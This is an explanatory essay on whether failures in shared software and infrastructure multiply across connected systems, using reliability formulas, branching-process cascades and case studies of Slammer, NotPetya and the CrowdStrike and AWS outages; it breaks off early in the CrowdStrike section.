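# Concentrated and distributed risk in automated decision systems: do failures multiply across connected infrastructure?

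## The claim and three things "multiplicative" can mean

Organisations leave more and more of their decisions to software, which approves payments, trades securities, disconnects faulty power lines and sorts job applications. Much of this software depends on a handful of operating systems, a few cloud companies that rent out computing power, code libraries reused in thousands of products and, lately, a small number of large AI models, which its users neither built nor control. Each of these is a *shared component*, meaning that many otherwise separate organisations depend on it. A *monoculture* is a population in which nearly everyone uses the same component and so has the same weaknesses. The term came into computer security from farming.

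Log4j, a small utility that programs use to record their own activity, illustrates how far a shared component can reach. In November 2021 Chinese researchers disclosed a flaw in it that let attackers take full control of a machine. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) estimates that millions or perhaps billions of devices contained Log4j. Many owners struggled to find it because it lay beneath layers of other software. Volunteers took two weeks to release a first fix, and attacks had begun by then.

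Episodes like this raise the question of *systemic risk*, the risk that a whole system, such as finance or electricity supply, stops working, not just some of its members. Experts disagree on what qualifies. In 2021, a ransomware attack closed the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States. A government agency responsible for national fuel supply might count that attack as systemic, while a financial regulator might not, since markets stayed stable. Forscey and colleagues judged in 2022 that large cyber incidents had so far been mostly manageable, and that none had come close to the 2008 financial crisis.

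Risk is *concentrated* when many organisations depend on few components, so that one failure reaches all of them. It is *distributed* when they depend on many different components, which fail at different times. If ten firms all use one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing in any year, all ten stop in one year out of a hundred. If each firm has its own equally unreliable supplier instead, at least one firm stops in roughly one year out of ten, but all ten practically never stop together. Each firm's own record shows the same failure rate under both arrangements.

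### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that concentration makes automated systems dangerous runs roughly as follows.

1. Many organisations depend on the same component.
2. That component has flaws, which an attacker can exploit or an accident can set off.
3. Automation has removed the manual fallback, and with it the delay while a person looks at a decision before it takes effect.
4. So when the component fails, its users fail together, and fast.
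5. Because those users also depend on one another, the failures multiply as they pass between them.

Hardly anyone disputes that organisations share components or that the components have flaws. The security specialist Daniel Geer defends the premise about automation in *A Rubicon*, observing that manual mechanisms rarely fail from the same cause and software mechanisms usually do. The premise is less secure than it looks, though, because without human delay, software that can spread a fault in seconds can sometimes detect and reverse one just as quickly. Economists at the International Monetary Fund have taken up the conclusion about simultaneous failure. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes cyber risk as increasingly a matter of correlated failures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*,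 Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry more about scale across common technologies than about new kinds of attack.

The last step is the weak one. Shared flaws explain why failures happen together, and automation explains why they happen fast, but neither explains why the damage would grow as it passes from one organisation to the next. That would require a failure to bring down systems that never had the flaw, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

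In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail together because one cause reaches all of them directly. When a power cut stops every lift in a street, for example, each lift stops because it has lost power, not because another lift stopped. In a *cascade*, a failure in one system causes failures in others that the original cause did not touch. For example, a car breaks down at a junction, the queue behind it blocks the previous junction, and soon drivers several streets away are at a standstill.

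A common cause and a cascade both produce *correlated failures*, meaning failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Counting how many systems failed at once therefore cannot distinguish the two. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction for infrastructure and add that "correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade". The term "contagion" can confuse the two, because Forscey and colleagues use it for identical copies failing together, whereas economists usually use it for trouble spreading from one bank to another, which is nearly the opposite.

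One incident can involve both a cascade and a common cause. In October 2021 an engineer at Facebook entered a faulty command during maintenance, and a bug in the tool that should have blocked it let it through. The command disconnected the company's data centres. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook then stopped doing so, and the network failure kept technicians from reaching the machines they needed to repair. This was a cascade inside Facebook, but a common cause for the small businesses that relied on it, because they all lost Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp at once for six hours.

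So the classification depends on where one starts counting. If the supplier is treated as the first victim, any outage can be classified as a cascade. A workable convention is to count every user of the failed component as hit directly, so that the cascade begins with people who did not use the component but suffered because somebody else did.

How far a cascade travels depends in part on what the sociologist Charles Perrow called *tight coupling*. *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his theory by the US health agency AHRQ, explains that a process in a tightly coupled system must finish within a certain time once it has begun, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow writes in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that complexity produces failures that interact in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling turns them into a cascade.

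Perrow thought such accidents unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that engineers can loosen the coupling. Their example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. Both measures are forms of *containment*, which means anything that stops a failure from spreading. If they are right that engineers can loosen the coupling, the fifth step of the argument describes a design choice more than a law of connected systems.

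### Failures that coincide

"Multiplicative" may refer to probabilities. Suppose each of ten systems has a 1% probability of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. Engineers rely on this kind of calculation when they install a second or third copy of a safety device. But copies of a device tend to fail for the same reasons, so their failures are often not independent.

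The usual correction is the *beta-factor model*. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto standard, a position it owes to its place in the safety standard IEC 61508. The model splits each system's failure probability, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from a common cause that strikes every system at once, and the remainder comes from causes peculiar to each system. For n systems,

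P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

If a tenth of each system's failures have a common cause, β = 0.1. The second term is then about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹, which is negligible next to the first, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The loss of all ten systems is therefore 10¹⁷ times more likely than it would be if their failures were independent.

| Ten systems, each failing with probability 1% | Independent | A tenth of failures from a common cause |
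|---|---|---|
| No system fails | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Two or more fail | 0.43% | 0.45% |
| All ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The expected number of failures, in the bottom row, is ten times 1%, or 0.1, in both columns, because averages add up whether or not the failures are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about expected losses across several sectors. Correlation doesn't change the average, but it enlarges the *tail*, the rare, very large losses. In the right-hand column, when at least two systems fail, all ten fail more than a fifth of the time. Periods without any failure also become slightly more common, so until the common cause occurs, a monoculture has a slightly better record than a diverse population, which can mislead anyone who judges safety by experience.

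Correlation leaves the expected damage unchanged only if damage is proportional to the number of failures. If losing all ten hospitals in a region does more than ten times the damage of losing one, because the patients have nowhere else to go, correlation raises the expected damage. On the other hand, the beta-factor model simplifies by assuming that a common cause affects every system, when a flaw may affect only one version of a program or only machines that were switched on at the time.

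The formula also shows why spare copies help less than expected. An eleventh identical system makes the second term about a hundred times smaller but leaves the first at 0.1%, so the total cannot fall below that. Only adding a system without the shared weakness reduces the first term.

For this meaning, the word "multiplicative" is close to backwards. The probabilities can be multiplied to give the reassuring figure of 10⁻²⁰ only if the failures are independent, and a common cause makes them dependent.

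A joint failure rate well above the product of the separate rates would confirm that failures coincide in this way, and a rate close to the product would refute it. The data needed for this test exist for electricity. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) examined 14 years of outages on the 614 lines of a large North American utility. Exactly two lines failed at the very start of 8.4% of incidents. If lines failed independently, that figure would be at most 0.2%. Of these pairs, 55% were adjacent lines, compared with 2% in a random draw weighted by how often each line fails. Dobson and colleagues suspect that protective equipment in substations disconnects two lines in response to one fault, which would be a common cause. Comparable figures for software are hard to find because the comparison requires each system's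 ordinary failure rate as well as a list of the days when many failed.

### Failures that cause further failures

A different meaning, and the one that best fits the talk of failures compounding as they travel, concerns propagation. Let λ, the *propagation ratio*, be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes λ failures on average, each of those causes λ more, which makes λ² in the next generation, and so on. The expected total is

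S = 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + …

Multiplying both sides by λ gives λS = λ + λ² + λ³ + …, which is the same series without its leading 1. So λS = S − 1, and therefore

S = 1/(1 − λ), provided that λ is less than 1.

The expected total is 2 when λ = 0.5, 10 when λ = 0.9, and 100 when λ = 0.99. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99, a 10% increase, makes the expected total ten times larger, so a system with λ close to 1 can look stable for years and then become much more dangerous after a modest change.

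If every failure causes the same loss, this total is also the *amplification factor*, which is the total loss divided by the loss of those hit directly. A value of 1 means that nothing spread. A large loss is not by itself evidence of propagation. A worldwide outage that directly stops 10,000 firms and goes no further has an amplification factor of 1, while a fire at one small factory that idles four customers of the same size has a factor of 5.

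At λ = 1 the formula breaks down, because each generation is on average as large as the one before and the sum grows without limit. Mathematicians call this kind of spread a branching process. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, apply it to power grids and explain that the process always dies out eventually if λ is at most 1, but has some chance of never dying out if λ is above 1. If λ is 1.5 and each failure spreads at random through a large population, about 42% of cascades still end early by chance. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes cascade sizes above the threshold as bimodal, clustering around small cascades and failures of the whole network.

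Any cascade among a finite number of firms must eventually die out. As it grows, more of the systems it reaches have already failed, so the effective ratio falls and growth is exponential only early on. Once half the population is down, a failure that would have caused 1.5 others causes 0.75, and the cascade shrinks. In the same random-mixing model, a runaway cascade at λ = 1.5 stops after reaching about 58% of the population.

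Connections between different kinds of infrastructure can push λ up even when each network is fairly safe alone. Suppose a failure in the electricity network causes 0.5 further failures there and 0.4 in telecommunications, and vice versa. Each network alone would turn one failure into a total of 2. Together they have a ratio of 0.9 and turn one failure into 10. In general, the ratios go in a table with a row and a column for each type of failure, and the table's largest eigenvalue (a single number that summarises its long-run growth) replaces λ. Qi and colleagues applied this method to simulated blackouts in a standard test grid, tracking line outages, lost supply and isolated parts of the network. They found that the grid was closer to the threshold when they included the links between these. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that failures compound across connected systems,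 but it depends on the size of the cross-links, which has to be measured.

A cascade can have the same ratio λ whether a generation lasts a minute or a month. Speed still matters because people intervene, and how many failures they prevent depends on how many generations have already passed. Suppose operators need an hour to halt a cascade in which every failure causes two more. If a generation takes 20 minutes, three generations follow the initial failure and the total is 15 failures. If automation shortens a generation to six minutes, ten generations follow and the total is 2,047. The premise about lost human delay therefore matters, but only where λ is high enough for the later generations to add many failures. With λ = 0.5, the two totals are 1.9 and 2.0.

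Measured ratios can be well below the threshold. Dobson and colleagues grouped the utility's 10,942 unplanned outages by time. A gap of more than an hour started a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute started a new generation within it. This gave 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the first generation, and a λ of 0.28. The formula then gives an amplification factor of 1.39, or 39 further outages for every hundred initial ones. Even at this modest ratio, the share of incidents with more than five lines out rose from 0.2% at the start to 2.7% after the cascades had run.

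Some of that 0.28 is probably not propagation. A storm that brings down one line after another leaves the same pattern of timestamps as a cascade. Dobson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for cascades with a weather-related outage and 0.13 for the rest, and they doubt that their method can separate propagation from the effects of bad weather. A single outage with a weather code was enough to put a whole cascade in the weather group, which by itself made longer cascades more likely to fall in that group. Timing alone therefore cannot distinguish a chain reaction from a common cause that acts gradually.

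Better evidence for propagation would be victims that the original cause could not have reached, and that failed because the systems they depend on had failed first. The Colonial Pipeline attack fits this pattern. The ransomware struck one company, the company shut its pipelines, and most of the losses fell on others downstream. If every victim of an incident used the faulty component, that refutes propagation for that incident. As Dobson and colleagues insist, an estimate of λ also has to include the failures that stopped immediately. A sample of only famous disasters leaves out the cases in which λ was zero.

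### Factors that multiply the loss

There is a humbler meaning, which needs neither coincidence nor spread. The cost of a single outage is roughly

loss = dependents × loss per hour × hours down

If 1,000 firms each lose $10,000 an hour for five hours, the total loss is $50 million. Doubling the number of firms doubles the loss, and doubling the hours as well brings it to $200 million, four times the original. In this sense, concentration and slow recovery multiply each other, even if the amplification factor is 1.

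The factors need not rise together, however. A supplier with twice as many customers may employ better engineers and restore service in half the time, leaving the loss per outage unchanged. The average loss depends heavily on whether larger outages last longer. Suppose half of all outages affect 100 firms and half affect 1,900, and half last one hour and half last nine. Multiplying the averages, 1,000 firms by five hours, gives an estimate of 5,000 firm-hours lost per outage. If the large outages are also the long ones, perhaps because the same repair crews have to visit every customer, the true average is 8,600. If the large ones are short, it is 1,400.

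The loss per hour is not constant either. Many firms can wait out the first hour of an outage at little cost, and a firm with a manual fallback may lose almost nothing for a day. Others run out of stock or cash on the second day and lose far more than on the first. An outage that lasts twice as long can therefore cause less than twice the loss, or much more than twice.

Some authors extend this way of thinking to risk in general and multiply together everything that seems to make a system dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki object that this makes a strong assumption, that the whole risk is zero if any factor is zero. The assumption is reasonable for an outage, since a service without users can fail without harming anyone, but often not for a long list of an AI system's properties. A system with no direct access to outside tools can still do damage if people act on what it tells them, so multiplying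 by "access" would wrongly give a risk of zero.

Incident records can test the multiplication if they list the number of dependents, the downtime and the losses separately. It would be confirmed if losses roughly quadruple when both the number of dependents and the downtime double. The multiplication would fail if large suppliers consistently recovered faster than small ones, or if customers' fallbacks covered most of the extra downtime.

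## Software monoculture: the 2003 warning and the worms that tested it

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known statement of the claim that shared flaws lead to compounding failures. Its seven authors, all computer security specialists, wrote about Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate they cite made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Several *worms*, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next over a network, had recently spread across the internet. The fastest kind needs no help from the computers' users. The trade association that published the paper had close ties to most of Microsoft's major competitors, as RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out. That interest is a good reason to check the argument, but doesn't make it wrong.

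### Spare copies and different copies

Geer and colleagues argue that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in two situations. The first is an attack on a unique and indispensable target, such as air traffic control or the emergency call system. Governments know where these targets are and can pay to guard them. The second is an attack that spreads from machine to machine and that nobody can stop. Ordinary home and office computers matter most in this case, because they are powerful enough to attack others and their owners are not security experts.

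In *Monoculture*, a short debate between Geer and Aucsmith (2003), Geer describes the mechanism as an infection in which a successful attack turns the victim into an attacker. If all the machines are alike, a worm only has to find the next one, whereas an attacker who faces many kinds of machine has to identify each one and prepare an attack that works on it.

The 2003 report distinguishes two defences. *Redundancy* means keeping spare copies, such as a second database server or a backup generator. It works well against random faults, because two machines rarely wear out on the same day, but it does little against an attack that can reach every copy, because the spares have the same flaw. *Diversity* means doing the same job with different kinds of machine, so that no single attack works on all of them. The beta-factor model leads to the same conclusion.

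In *A Rubicon* (2018), Geer made the stronger claim that redundancy adds to the risk from a deliberate attacker. This is true if breaking into one copy gives the attacker access to the rest. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of having a careless administrator. With ten copies, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of finding at least one way in, and with a hundred copies, 63%. If the copies cannot reach one another, an extra copy does not add to the risk in this way.

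As a remedy, Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in a government. They said this limit "would moot monoculture risk" but gave no calculation to support the figure. They also wanted governments to force Microsoft to offer its Office programs on rival systems and to publish the technical details that competitors needed. They saw little value in splitting the company into operating system and applications businesses, because that would only create two monopolies.

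Part of their case concerns the quality of Microsoft's products more than their sameness. They estimate that Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors, assume that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and infer that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. They do not check this estimate against a count of actual flaws. Geer later gave Microsoft credit for pausing new releases to deal with its security problems. The argument about sameness does not depend on this part, because a well-written system that everyone uses is still a common cause of failure, though it would fail less often.

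### Slammer

One of Geer and colleagues' main examples of a cascade was Slammer, a worm that had struck eight months before they published. In *Slammer Worm Dissection*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread by recording traffic sent to unused internet addresses, which should receive no ordinary messages.

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had issued a fix about six months earlier. The worm fitted into one 404-byte message, and an infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Earlier worms such as Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, had to open a connection and wait for each target to reply.

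Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. A rough calculation shows why Slammer spread so fast. During the early growth, an infected machine sent about 4,000 messages a second on average. Of the roughly 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, at least 75,000, or one in 57,000, belonged to machines with the flaw. Each infected machine therefore found a new victim about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The observed time was a little shorter, as one would expect if there were more vulnerable machines than the researchers could count.

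At that rate, an infected machine would have found about 250 victims in an hour if enough vulnerable machines had remained, so the propagation ratio λ was far above 1. Few did remain, because Slammer infected more than 90% of them within 10 minutes.

Growth had slowed well before then. According to slides from the same research, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, the outbreak grew exponentially for only about the first 40 seconds. It then slowed because the worm increasingly hit machines it had already infected and because it overloaded the network it was using. At 4,000 messages a second each, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million messages a second. The measured peak, which came after about three minutes, was around 55 million because the copies were competing for bandwidth.

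Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's messages, which was easy because hardly any important traffic used the same channel. This relieved the networks but prevented almost no infections. Containment by hand takes about an hour, and Slammer had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines within minutes. The outbreak stopped growing mainly because few vulnerable machines were left to infect.

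Under the 50% rule, half of the vulnerable servers would have run different software and escaped Slammer. The worm would still have infected the other half long before anyone blocked it, because each infected machine would have needed only about 29 seconds to find a new victim, and the number of infections would have doubled about every 20 seconds. Moore and colleagues estimate that a similar worm could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour. Before Slammer, attackers had not regarded groups that small as promising targets for this kind of worm. Diversity therefore limits how many machines one attack can reach, but a 50% limit would not eliminate the risk, because the remaining groups would still be large enough to attack.

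The size of the outbreak also complicates using Slammer as evidence about Windows. Geer and colleagues describe Slammer and an earlier worm, Nimda, as attacks on "millions of Windows-based computers". The researchers who measured Slammer recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour. They consider this a lower limit, partly because errors in the worm's random-number generator kept them from observing some infected machines. Still, a component with perhaps a hundred thousand exposed users, far short of a 94% market share, was enough to disrupt networks on several continents.

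Whether Slammer was a cascade depends on which victims you count. Every infected server had the faulty software. Under the convention that treats all users of a failed component as hit directly, the infections were a common-cause failure, even though the worm spread from server to server. The way it spread determined how fast servers were infected, but it could infect only those with the flaw.

Slammer also disrupted computers that didn't have the flaw it exploited. Infected servers saturated their sites' connections, so every other computer at those sites lost internet access. Routers crashed under the load. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals, and airlines cancelled flights. These were cascades in the strict sense. Nobody seems to have added up their cost, so Slammer has no known amplification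 factor. The networks of most companies that run the internet's main long-distance links stayed stable throughout.

The case also shows the limits of the 2003 report's argument that risk grows faster than the number of computers. Geer and colleagues reason that a network's value rises with the number of possible connections in it, which roughly quadruples when the number of computers doubles. But a worm can take over each machine only once, so doubling a monoculture of this kind can at most double the number of victims. The outbreak also spreads faster, since a random search finds victims twice as quickly when there are twice as many. The total damage grows with the square of the number of computers only if this speed leaves defenders too little time to respond and so makes each infection correspondingly more damaging.

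### What diversity costs and what it buys

Slammer reached almost every machine that had the flaw, but very few of the machines that ran Microsoft software. Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, came to think they had paid too little attention to this difference. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still called monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the analysis. One was that computers with the same operating system are much less alike than potatoes of the same variety. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. The others had different settings, up-to-date antivirus software or firewalls that kept the worm out.

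This is a fair correction to the idea that all the machines would fail together, and it means that market share is a poor measure of exposure. But the 2003 warning can still be reasonably defended, because it requires only that many machines fail at once, and ten million is over a hundred times as many as Slammer infected. The warning also covered patching. Microsoft issued 39 required fixes in the first eight and a half months of 2003, about one every six days. Ordinary users could not keep up, and the operators of critical systems were often afraid that a fix would break something. Differences in patching therefore protect some machines but guarantee that others are unprotected.

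The security specialist Marcus Ranum had rejected the 2003 report from the start and debated Schneier again in 2010. Securosis, a security research firm, summarised his reply in *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons*. Ranum argued that organisations patch at different rates, that many systems are only loosely connected or are on closed networks, and that comparisons with living organisms are poor. He also observed that attackers had broken into systems every week for 15 years and that the internet was still running.

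Fifteen years without a collapse is evidence against the more alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about rare events, because a monoculture is expected to have a good record between them. Securosis sided with Ranum, mainly because companies had become good at restoring systems from backups. But one of its readers pointed out that most attackers wanted to use the machines they took over, so they had a reason to keep them working. The reader wrote that the risks of monoculture might return in a war against a country's infrastructure. NotPetya, seven years later, was roughly that kind of attack.

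Schneier's other two criticisms are that diversity is expensive, because a company that runs two operating systems needs experts in both, and that one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that they haven't. Dave Aucsmith had made a similar point in his debate with Geer, saying that airlines standardise their aircraft to save money, even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet.

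The limit proposed in 2003 largely answers this objection, because it applied to an industry and not to each firm within it. Commenters on the copy of the essay *Software Monoculture* on Schneier's blog made the same reply. A farmer may grow one variety of potato as long as the neighbours grow others, and if half the companies in a country use a different system, half the country keeps working. Similarly, an airline may fly a uniform fleet as long as its competitors fly something else. Some of the cost remains, since software suppliers would have to write for every system, and a government bound by the limit would need to run at least two itself.

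Schneier also argued that two varieties are little better than one, and that a mixed network can be less secure because an attacker can choose its weakest part. Whether he is right depends on how much has to fail to cause serious harm. Suppose each operating system independently has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that disables every machine using it.

| Equally common operating systems | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail | Average share of machines lost |
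|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

Using two systems instead of one makes it ten times less likely that a country loses all its hospitals at once, but it nearly doubles the chance of a break-in on a network where any foothold is enough. A commenter on CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, a page from a Princeton technology policy centre, applied this reasoning to worms that flood the internet. If infecting a few percent of all machines is enough to take the network down, three operating systems give attackers three chances to do it. Slammer supports the premise that a few percent is enough. Diversity again leaves the average loss unchanged, but it makes the largest losses rarer and trouble more frequent.

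The independence that the table assumes is also hard to obtain. Schneier pointed out that all major operating systems have to follow the same communication standards, and Geer agrees that a shared standard can itself be a monoculture. Programmers make similar mistakes everywhere. The Log4j library ran on both Windows and Linux, so a limit on operating systems would not have divided its users. Independence also matters less if attackers can easily find a separate flaw in each system, and AI tools are now making that easier.

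A monoculture can include a cheaper kind of diversity. A computer can arrange a program's contents in memory differently each time it starts. Every copy still does the same job, but an attack that relies on a fixed arrangement fails on most of them. Microsoft built this into Windows Vista. In *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, eWeek described it as creating software diversity within a single operating system, and expected it to block most of the memory tricks used in about two-thirds of worm attacks. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, conclude that a monoculture with this kind of automated diversity is a sensible defence.

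Their reasoning came out of a 2007 workshop on the US Air Force's plan to give all its desktop computers nearly identical software. Schneider (2008) describes the workshop in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. It separated three kinds of attack. *Configuration attacks* exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up, and a monoculture helps against them because experts can prepare one good configuration for everyone. *Technology attacks* exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, though automated diversity can partly offset the harm. *Trust attacks* exploit the trust between machines inside a network. A mixture of systems can increase this danger, since one weak machine may give an attacker access to the rest. The participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, but they had no data on it.

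Slammer's infected machines could each have found about 250 victims an hour. If random arrangement had let only one attack in 250 succeed, that number would have fallen to about one, and operators who cleaned machines within the hour would have kept λ below 1. The remaining attacks would usually have crashed their targets, leaving them unable to spread the worm but also unable to do their jobs. Schneider's report acknowledges that this kind of diversity turns break-ins into outages. It therefore protects secrets better than services, and an organisation whose decisions depend on these machines would still face the simultaneous crashes it fears.

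Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Application Communities*, propose using the sameness as a defence. Many independent copies of a program monitor for attacks, and the first to detect one alerts the others. The idea is attractive because what threatens one copy threatens them all. Against Slammer, however, both the warning and the response would have had to arrive within a minute or two.

### Manual fallbacks and NotPetya

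In *A Rubicon*, Geer extends the argument from operating systems to automation. Manual methods seldom fail together, so a society that replaces them with software loses diversity it already had. He adds that dependence is transitive, so a firm that relies on a supplier also relies on whatever that supplier relies on, usually without knowing it. Rarer failures can increase the risk, because people assume the system is safe and depend on it more. Geer therefore wants countries to keep non-digital alternatives, such as cash, and to use them regularly. He argues that maintaining them is cheap, while rebuilding them once they disappear would cost more than any country could raise.

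Geer (2024), in *It Is Time to Act*, repeated the case a week after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. He insisted there was nothing new to say about it, but he drew attention to specialist suppliers that serve the large general ones and create correlated risks their customers cannot see.

The point about transitivity is correct, but it doesn't show how much of a loss spreads. If a shop depends on a haulier and the haulier depends on a software company, a failure at the software company can affect the shop. But if each firm passes on half of what it suffers, a firm three steps away suffers only an eighth of the original loss. Economists have to measure the share passed on, and they have tried to do so for only a few cyberattacks, including NotPetya.

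Russian military intelligence released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian organisations. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, call it the most damaging cyberattack up to that time. The attackers had hidden a back door in updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine commonly used to report their taxes. Multinational companies used M.E.Doc in their Ukrainian subsidiaries, and the malware spread from there through their networks to offices around the world.

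NotPetya spread inside those networks by exploiting a flaw in Windows, using a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked two months earlier. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, but stolen passwords also worked on machines with the fix, so one neglected computer could endanger many well-maintained ones. NotPetya then encrypted the data. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers aimed to paralyse its victims and had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes.

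In this attack, the protections the critics favoured did less than the critics had hoped. Differences in patching slowed the malware only until it obtained a password, and randomising memory layout doesn't stop an attacker who logs in normally. The stolen passwords and the doctored update were both what Birman and Schneider call trust attacks. A fully diverse set of operating systems would have blocked much of the spread, because the malware was built for Windows, but the companies would still have had the back door in Ukraine.

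Separation limited the damage at the advertising group WPP, which lost only about $15 million. Crosignani and colleagues attribute this to its systems not being fully integrated. Geer's manual fallbacks also helped. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers over ten days, but its volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the rest by hand. Fallbacks did not prevent serious disruption, however. Maersk still lost about $300 million, and employees at TNT Express, FedEx's European subsidiary, were still using manual processes six weeks after the attack while customers waited for deliveries and invoices.

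### The losses passed to customers

Crosignani and colleagues studied how NotPetya affected firms that were never infected but bought from firms that were. They searched company filings and some 4,500 newspaper articles and identified eight large listed companies that the malware had hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. They then used a database of trading relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these eight.

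They compared the profits of these customers before and after the attack with those of firms in the same country, industry and size group that did not buy from any of the eight. They give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen Marine, which the attack did not hit. If the first does worse than the second after June 2017, the likely reason is the disruption at Maersk. A recession would have affected both firms, so the comparison largely removes the kind of gradual common cause that makes power-line records hard to interpret. The two groups also had similar trends before the attack.

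The customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms, a quarter of what the typical firm in the sample earned. Crosignani and colleagues calculate that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, against $1.8 billion for the eight companies hit directly. They call this a fourfold amplification, comparing the customers' losses with those of the direct victims. The amplification factor includes both groups' losses, so it is (1.8 + 7.3)/1.8, or about 5.

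That number is uncertain because the standard error on the 1.3% is 0.6%, which implies a 95% range from about 0.1% to 2.5%. If the customers' loss scales in proportion, the amplification factor could be between about 1.4 and 9. MLex's news report on the research, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused 15 billion loss to customers*, gives twice the later figure in its title, probably from an earlier draft. The journal version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), still gives the fourfold amplification. The eight companies are also only some of the direct victims, since the study leaves out Ukrainian and Russian firms, unlisted companies, hospitals and government agencies. There is no reason to think that their losses passed to others in the same proportion.

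Even so, this is good evidence for a cascade. The customers lost money because their suppliers had stopped working, not because they shared the suppliers' flaw. On the central estimate, most of the damage fell on firms that could not have protected themselves by improving their own computers.

However, Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. If each group had lost four times as much as the one before it, the next would have lost about $29 billion and the one after that $117 billion, and losses that large would have been hard to miss. The figures don't fit a steady decline either. A factor of 5 would correspond to λ = 0.8 if each step passed on the same share, but then the first customers would have lost only $1.4 billion. NotPetya's losses instead grew sharply at the first step and almost disappeared from the data at the second, although a small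 loss spread over thousands of firms could have escaped detection.

The study suggests why the losses stopped. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected industry had no measurable fall in profits, while those with one to four had a fall equal to 2.9% of assets. Customers also spent their cash reserves and drew on existing bank credit lines. They paid higher interest on this borrowing but did not cut jobs or investment. Crosignani and colleagues note that the disruption was temporary and came during an economic expansion, when credit was easy to get. Losses from the same attack might have spread further in a financial crisis.

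The eight companies' own suppliers did not suffer a significant loss either. They could often keep delivering or sell to someone else, whereas a customer that needs a particular part soon may have no other source. Within six months, the companies' customers had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable firms had, and in the following year they were more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them.

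## Faulty updates and cloud outages: CrowdStrike in 2024 and AWS in 2025

On 19 July 2024, a faulty routine update from CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon software watches large organisations' computers for signs of attack, stopped over a hundred times as many computers as Slammer had. Unlike the damage from NotPetya, this was accidental. Fifteen months later, a timing error inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted its most popular group of data centres for more than half a day. Both outages began in a shared component, but CrowdStrike's update did nearly all its damage directly, while the AWS failure caused further failures within AWS.

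### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

Falcon runs partly in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Security companies want kernel access because software there can observe the whole machine, starts early and is hard for an intruder to switch off. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't fail and restart as an ordinary program can, so an error there can bring down the whole computer.

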